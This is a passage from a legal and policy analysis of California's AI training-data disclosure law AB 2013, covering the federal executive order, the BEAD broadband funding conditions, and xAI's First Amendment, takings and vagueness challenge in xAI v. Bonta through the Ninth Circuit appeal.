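But states would face extra obstacles in a BEAD case. The statute exempts BEAD decisions from the law that lets courts set aside arbitrary agency action. In suits brought under the statute, courts must also uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this rule doesn't cover claims that the agency exceeded its power, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Morrison Foerster adds that the administration might rely on a clause requiring recipients of BEAD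 subgrants to be capable of complying with federal law. During the first Trump administration, appeals courts split over a similar argument about policing grants for "sanctuary" cities.

Even a lawful condition might not persuade California to change its policy. Gibson Dunn's lawyers doubt that about $20 billion, spread over all the states, is enough. Bullock thinks the threat would work better on smaller conservative states, which need the money more and have less reason to fight the administration.

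California could not easily have challenged the order in court in December 2025. Most of it only calls for later action, so the federal government would have argued that there was nothing yet to review. In *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, a statement his office released on the day of the signing, Governor Gavin Newsom accuses Trump and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, of "running a con." The statement describes California laws on frontier models, child safety, deepfakes, performers' digital likenesses and robocalls, but doesn't mention AB 2013. The omission suggests that AB 2013 was not among the laws Newsom most wanted to publicize, though it is weak evidence of how hard the state would defend the law in court.

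### What the administration carried out in 2026

Commerce's list, its BEAD notice and the FTC's policy statement were all due on March 11, 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported on April 24 that agencies had not completed or publicly announced any of them. Some websites say that Commerce published its list on the due date, but this contradicts Axios' report. Commerce does not appear to have published the list since then. Without it, the FCC's 90 days have not begun, and Commerce has no official finding against AB 2013 on which to base a funding condition.

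The White House issued its legislative recommendation in March 2026. Axios describes the four-page document as more a list of priorities than a detailed plan. Congress has not enacted it. The bipartisan draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June is a more concrete threat to AB 2013.

The Justice Department took its first court action against a state AI law in April 2026. xAI had sued Colorado on April 9 over the state's algorithmic discrimination law. On April 24 the department asked to join the case, and the court allowed it. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, the department didn't respond when asked whether this was part of the work the order had started.

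This intervention is less of a precedent for AB 2013 than it may appear. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that xAI made several constitutional arguments, including that Colorado's disclosure requirements compel speech, but the Justice Department relied only on the Equal Protection Clause. It argued that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate to even out results between groups, while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

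The department may still agree with xAI about compelled speech. It joined the case under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 specifically for equal protection suits, which may explain why it left out the First Amendment. AB 2013 doesn't require or permit anyone to treat people differently by race or sex, so the department would need another legal basis for joining a case against it.

Colorado's law remained the administration's main example even after the state repealed it. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the law. Other states were not obviously deterred. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were increasingly regulating AI by June.

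### The broadband money

The order's BEAD condition applies to "non-deployment" funds, the program money that states planned to spend on something other than building networks. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, withdrew its approval of such spending in June 2025, and about $20 billion was still on hold a year later.

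In House testimony on June 30, 2026, NTIA head Arielle Roth told Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that there was "no final decision" on the notice about state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Matsui, who co-sponsors a bill to repeal the executive order, answered that Congress had not made broadband money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

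Roth promised guidance on the remaining money that summer, but NTIA issued only part of it. In early September, the agency put some of the funds into a new round of bidding for broadband projects and left other uses for a later update (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). States were still waiting for the rest at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

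California accepted $1.4 billion from BEAD on November 3, 2026, under conditions that it disputes. The terms require states to stop enforcing net neutrality rules, which make internet providers treat all websites and apps equally, and any rules that influence broadband prices (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026). They come from NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), which the agency updated in November 2025, before Trump signed the order. NTIA's May 2026 summary of required state contract language, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), covers broadband rates, net neutrality and construction permits, but not AI.

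California therefore appears to have accepted the $1.4 billion without giving up any power to enforce AB 2013. NTIA can attach special conditions to a single state's award, but the public dispute over California's award is about telecommunications rules. The order's AI condition also would not apply to this money, because it is for deployment. The Markup put California's total potential BEAD funding at $1.8 billion, so an AI condition could still affect roughly $400 million.

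The state's handling of the net neutrality terms suggests how it might respond if Commerce did impose such a condition. California's utilities commission accepted the grant but told Commerce in a letter that the terms were vague and did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave the letter little weight. If California did the same with AB 2013, it could keep enforcing the law but would risk a dispute over whether it had to return the money.

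## The First Amendment challenge to AB 2013 in xAI v. Bonta

xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, three days before the law's first deadline. President Trump had signed the executive order, with its clause on compelled disclosure, 18 days earlier. *xAI v. Bonta* is one of the first cases to test in a federal appeals court whether states may require such disclosures, according to the Open Markets Institute (2026), an antimonopoly group that supports California in the case.

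xAI's claims rest on the Constitution and not on preemption, so Congress could not undo a win for the company by amending a statute.

xAI has posted a summary that lists broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. In a footnote to *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI calls the summary a precaution and says it reveals no trade secrets. The company fears that California will find it inadequate and demand more. Judge Jesus Bernal asked the state for a further filing after a hearing on February 23, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI complained that California still had not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement action, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2026).

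### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment's limits on compelled speech apply to facts as well as opinions. xAI relies on *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell donors what share of their collections had gone to charity. xAI argues that AB 2013 likewise makes it publish content it would rather not disclose.

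xAI also accuses California of favoring some viewpoints over others. It points to the exemptions for security, aviation and defense systems, and to a legislative analysis that presented the summaries as a way to find and reduce bias. On this theory, California is trying to influence Grok's answers by exposing the data behind them.

How much California has to prove depends on which of three tests the court applies.

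| Test | When it applies | What California must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that regulate noncommercial speech because of its content or viewpoint | A compelling interest, and a rule narrowly tailored to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny, under *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, by means no more extensive than necessary |
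| The more lenient *Zauderer* test (1985) | Compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, without an unjustified or undue burden |

Few laws survive strict scrutiny, and AB 2013 would have trouble. xAI already publishes "model cards," which report how its models perform on tests, and it argues that these help consumers more than information about datasets. A court applying strict scrutiny could treat model cards as a less intrusive way to inform the public. Under *Zauderer* that alternative would hardly matter, because the state doesn't need to choose the best method. *Central Hudson* sets an intermediate standard, and the result under it may depend on evidence about whether anyone uses the dataset summaries.

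California can get either of the easier tests only if the summaries are commercial speech. The Supreme Court has usually defined commercial speech as speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction, which a summary of datasets doesn't do. But the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has used a broader definition for disclosures that governments require. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), it treated drug makers' mandatory reports to Oregon as commercial speech.

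### Judge Bernal's ruling

Bernal denied the preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his order at length. He found that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use to choose among AI models, and he saw nothing political in that. For example, someone might want to know whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data before relying on its medical answers.

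Bernal also rejected the claim that California was trying to control what Grok says. xAI had quoted a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," but it came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the law itself. Some consumers may use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, which Bernal thought they were entitled to do.

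xAI's best precedent was *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by another of Musk's companies. There the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderated certain controversial kinds of content. Bernal distinguished that case, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, notes in a brief supporting California. The group explains that the earlier law made companies reveal their opinions on contested political subjects, in categories the state had chosen. AB 2013 asks for facts about datasets, and developers write the summaries in their own words.

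The distinction is convincing for most of the 12 topics, such as the number of data points or the dates of collection. It is weaker for the two that ask about purpose, which xAI emphasizes on appeal: how the datasets further the system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned or modified them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sees no controversy in either. That is true of removing duplicates, but a developer that filters out hateful or partisan material is making a judgment closer to the ones in *X Corp.*

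Because Bernal found that the law regulated commercial speech, he had to choose between the two less demanding tests. He was tempted to apply *Zauderer* because the summaries seemed factual and not unduly burdensome, but he chose *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. But he acknowledged that later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law is more extensive than necessary.

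Bernal ruled against xAI even though he wrote that it had a "distinct possibility" of winning, because a preliminary injunction requires a likelihood of success and he thought the evidence was too thin to show one. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) that he did not declare AB 2013 constitutional.

His reasoning leaves California with a difficult choice. If the state accepts summaries as general as OpenAI's, the law places little burden on developers but also does little for consumers. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful, but it would also strengthen xAI's complaints about the burden and its trade secrets.

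### Trade secrets and vagueness

xAI's second constitutional claim rests on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property of this kind. xAI says its secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. It gives the example of legal data. Most developers would think of the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might train a better model, and competitors could copy it once they knew the source.

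xAI makes two arguments that AB 2013 takes this property. First, it argues that a trade secret is valuable because it is secret, so forced publication destroys its value entirely, much as the government would take land by letting strangers occupy it. Second, it argues that AB 2013 is a taking even under the balancing test that courts use for ordinary regulation, because xAI would lose its competitive advantage and the law would upset expectations it relied on when investing. Courts usually remedy a taking with money rather than an injunction, but xAI says California offers no way to claim compensation.

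xAI's most useful precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. California's supporters like to compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label, and because of this case the comparison can also help xAI. The decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit, however.

The dates weaken xAI's argument about expectations. xAI began developing its models in 2023, before Irwin introduced AB 2013 in January 2024. But it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after Newsom signed the law. In *Monsanto*, the Court found no taking of data that the company submitted knowing the government could disclose it. California could argue that xAI likewise had fair warning about any data it acquired after September 2024.

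According to Popular AI, California's main reply is that AB 2013 requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal also wanted specifics, writing that xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to succeed. Courts routinely let companies file trade secret details under seal, which weakens any argument by xAI that it can't describe its secrets in a public filing without giving them away.

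The third claim is that AB 2013 is too vague. Under due process, a law must give fair notice of what it requires and give officials some standard for enforcing it. xAI objects that the statute never defines "dataset," which might mean each collection that a developer downloads or a category as broad as public internet data. It also says that a "high-level summary" could run to 100 words or 100 pages. This complaint has some support, since two large developers read the same words very differently. OpenAI published a few paragraphs, and Anthropic published a longer document.

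Bernal was not persuaded. Whatever "high-level summary" means on its own, the law follows it with a precise list of topics, and xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its own complaint. He also did not think the phrase "including, but not limited to" invalidated the law, because the Ninth Circuit has upheld laws that list no factors at all. He left for later evidence the question of how to read AB 2013's references to data used to "train" a system in one place and datasets used in its "development" in another. xAI considers the second group much larger.

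### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed its opening brief in May 2026. It called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom," as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. The company again asked for strict scrutiny. It argued that the summaries are not commercial speech, because they propose no transaction and it has no economic motive to publish them. It also argued that *Stolfi* concerned reports to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 makes companies address the public directly.

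California answered in July that facts that help consumers choose among AI models are "classic commercial speech," according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, adds that a company's lack of economic motive to disclose proves little, since cigarette companies would also rather not print health warnings. This argument is strong because governments seldom need to compel disclosures that companies want to make.

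The group also argues that Bernal should have used *Zauderer*. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), a case about safety notices for cellphone buyers, the Ninth Circuit held that this test can apply even when a disclosure isn't meant to prevent deception. A three-judge panel normally has to follow the circuit's earlier decisions, so California could face an easier test on appeal than the one it passed in March. According to the group, xAI has stopped arguing that the disclosures are non-factual or controversial, which would remove one obstacle to using *Zauderer*.

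The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, also supports California. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute favors a relaxed test for laws that help the public get accurate information about commercial products. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That limit is hard to define because consumers might be curious about almost anything a company does, and Bernal had noted that curiosity alone is generally not a substantial state interest. Still, judges often press a side they end up supporting. The court had not published a decision by November 28, and the proceedings before Bernal are on hold until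 it rules.

Popular AI's account of the arguments on appeal mentions no filing by the United States. The Justice Department has supported xAI in disputes with other states, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). It joined the company's lawsuit against Colorado in April, and in August it filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI "nudify" tools, which create fake nude images of people.

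### What each outcome would mean

If the Ninth Circuit upholds Bernal's ruling, AB 2013 stays in force and the case returns to him. The broader effect would depend on the court's reasons. If the court adopts *Zauderer*, xAI's First Amendment claim would probably fail, and the executive order's disclosure theory would be weak against factual disclosure laws throughout the circuit. If it only agrees that xAI has not yet presented enough evidence, the company could try again with specific trade secrets and research on what consumers do with the summaries. Either way, Congress could still preempt AB 2013.

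If xAI wins, the Ninth Circuit could order an injunction or tell Bernal to reconsider under a stricter test. xAI's speech and takings claims challenge AB 2013 only as applied to xAI, so other developers would still have to post summaries, though they could cite the decision in their own defense. The company asked for an order against the attorney general and his staff, so local prosecutors and private plaintiffs might argue that the injunction didn't cover them.

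How much the administration gained from a ruling against AB 2013 would depend on the legal ground. California's legislature could fix vagueness by defining "dataset" and "high-level," and could respond to a takings ruling by letting developers withhold trade secrets. A First Amendment ruling would be harder to fix. It would give Commerce a judicial basis for listing AB 2013 and the AI Litigation Task Force a precedent to use against other disclosure laws. Legal experts worry that such a ruling could nullify existing and future AI transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

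A ruling that applies strict scrutiny to AB 2013 could make federal rules harder to defend, including any FCC disclosure standard, because the First Amendment limits them too. A court might well apply strict scrutiny to the catastrophic-risk plans in the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would contain more opinion than the data-point counts that AB 2013 requires.

The Supreme Court may ultimately decide which test applies. In a March 2026 brief, xAI (2026) urged the justices to review *Stolfi*, and a request to put that decision on hold was still pending before them in July. If the Court narrowed the definition of commercial speech, California could lose the basis for Bernal's ruling even after winning in the Ninth Circuit.
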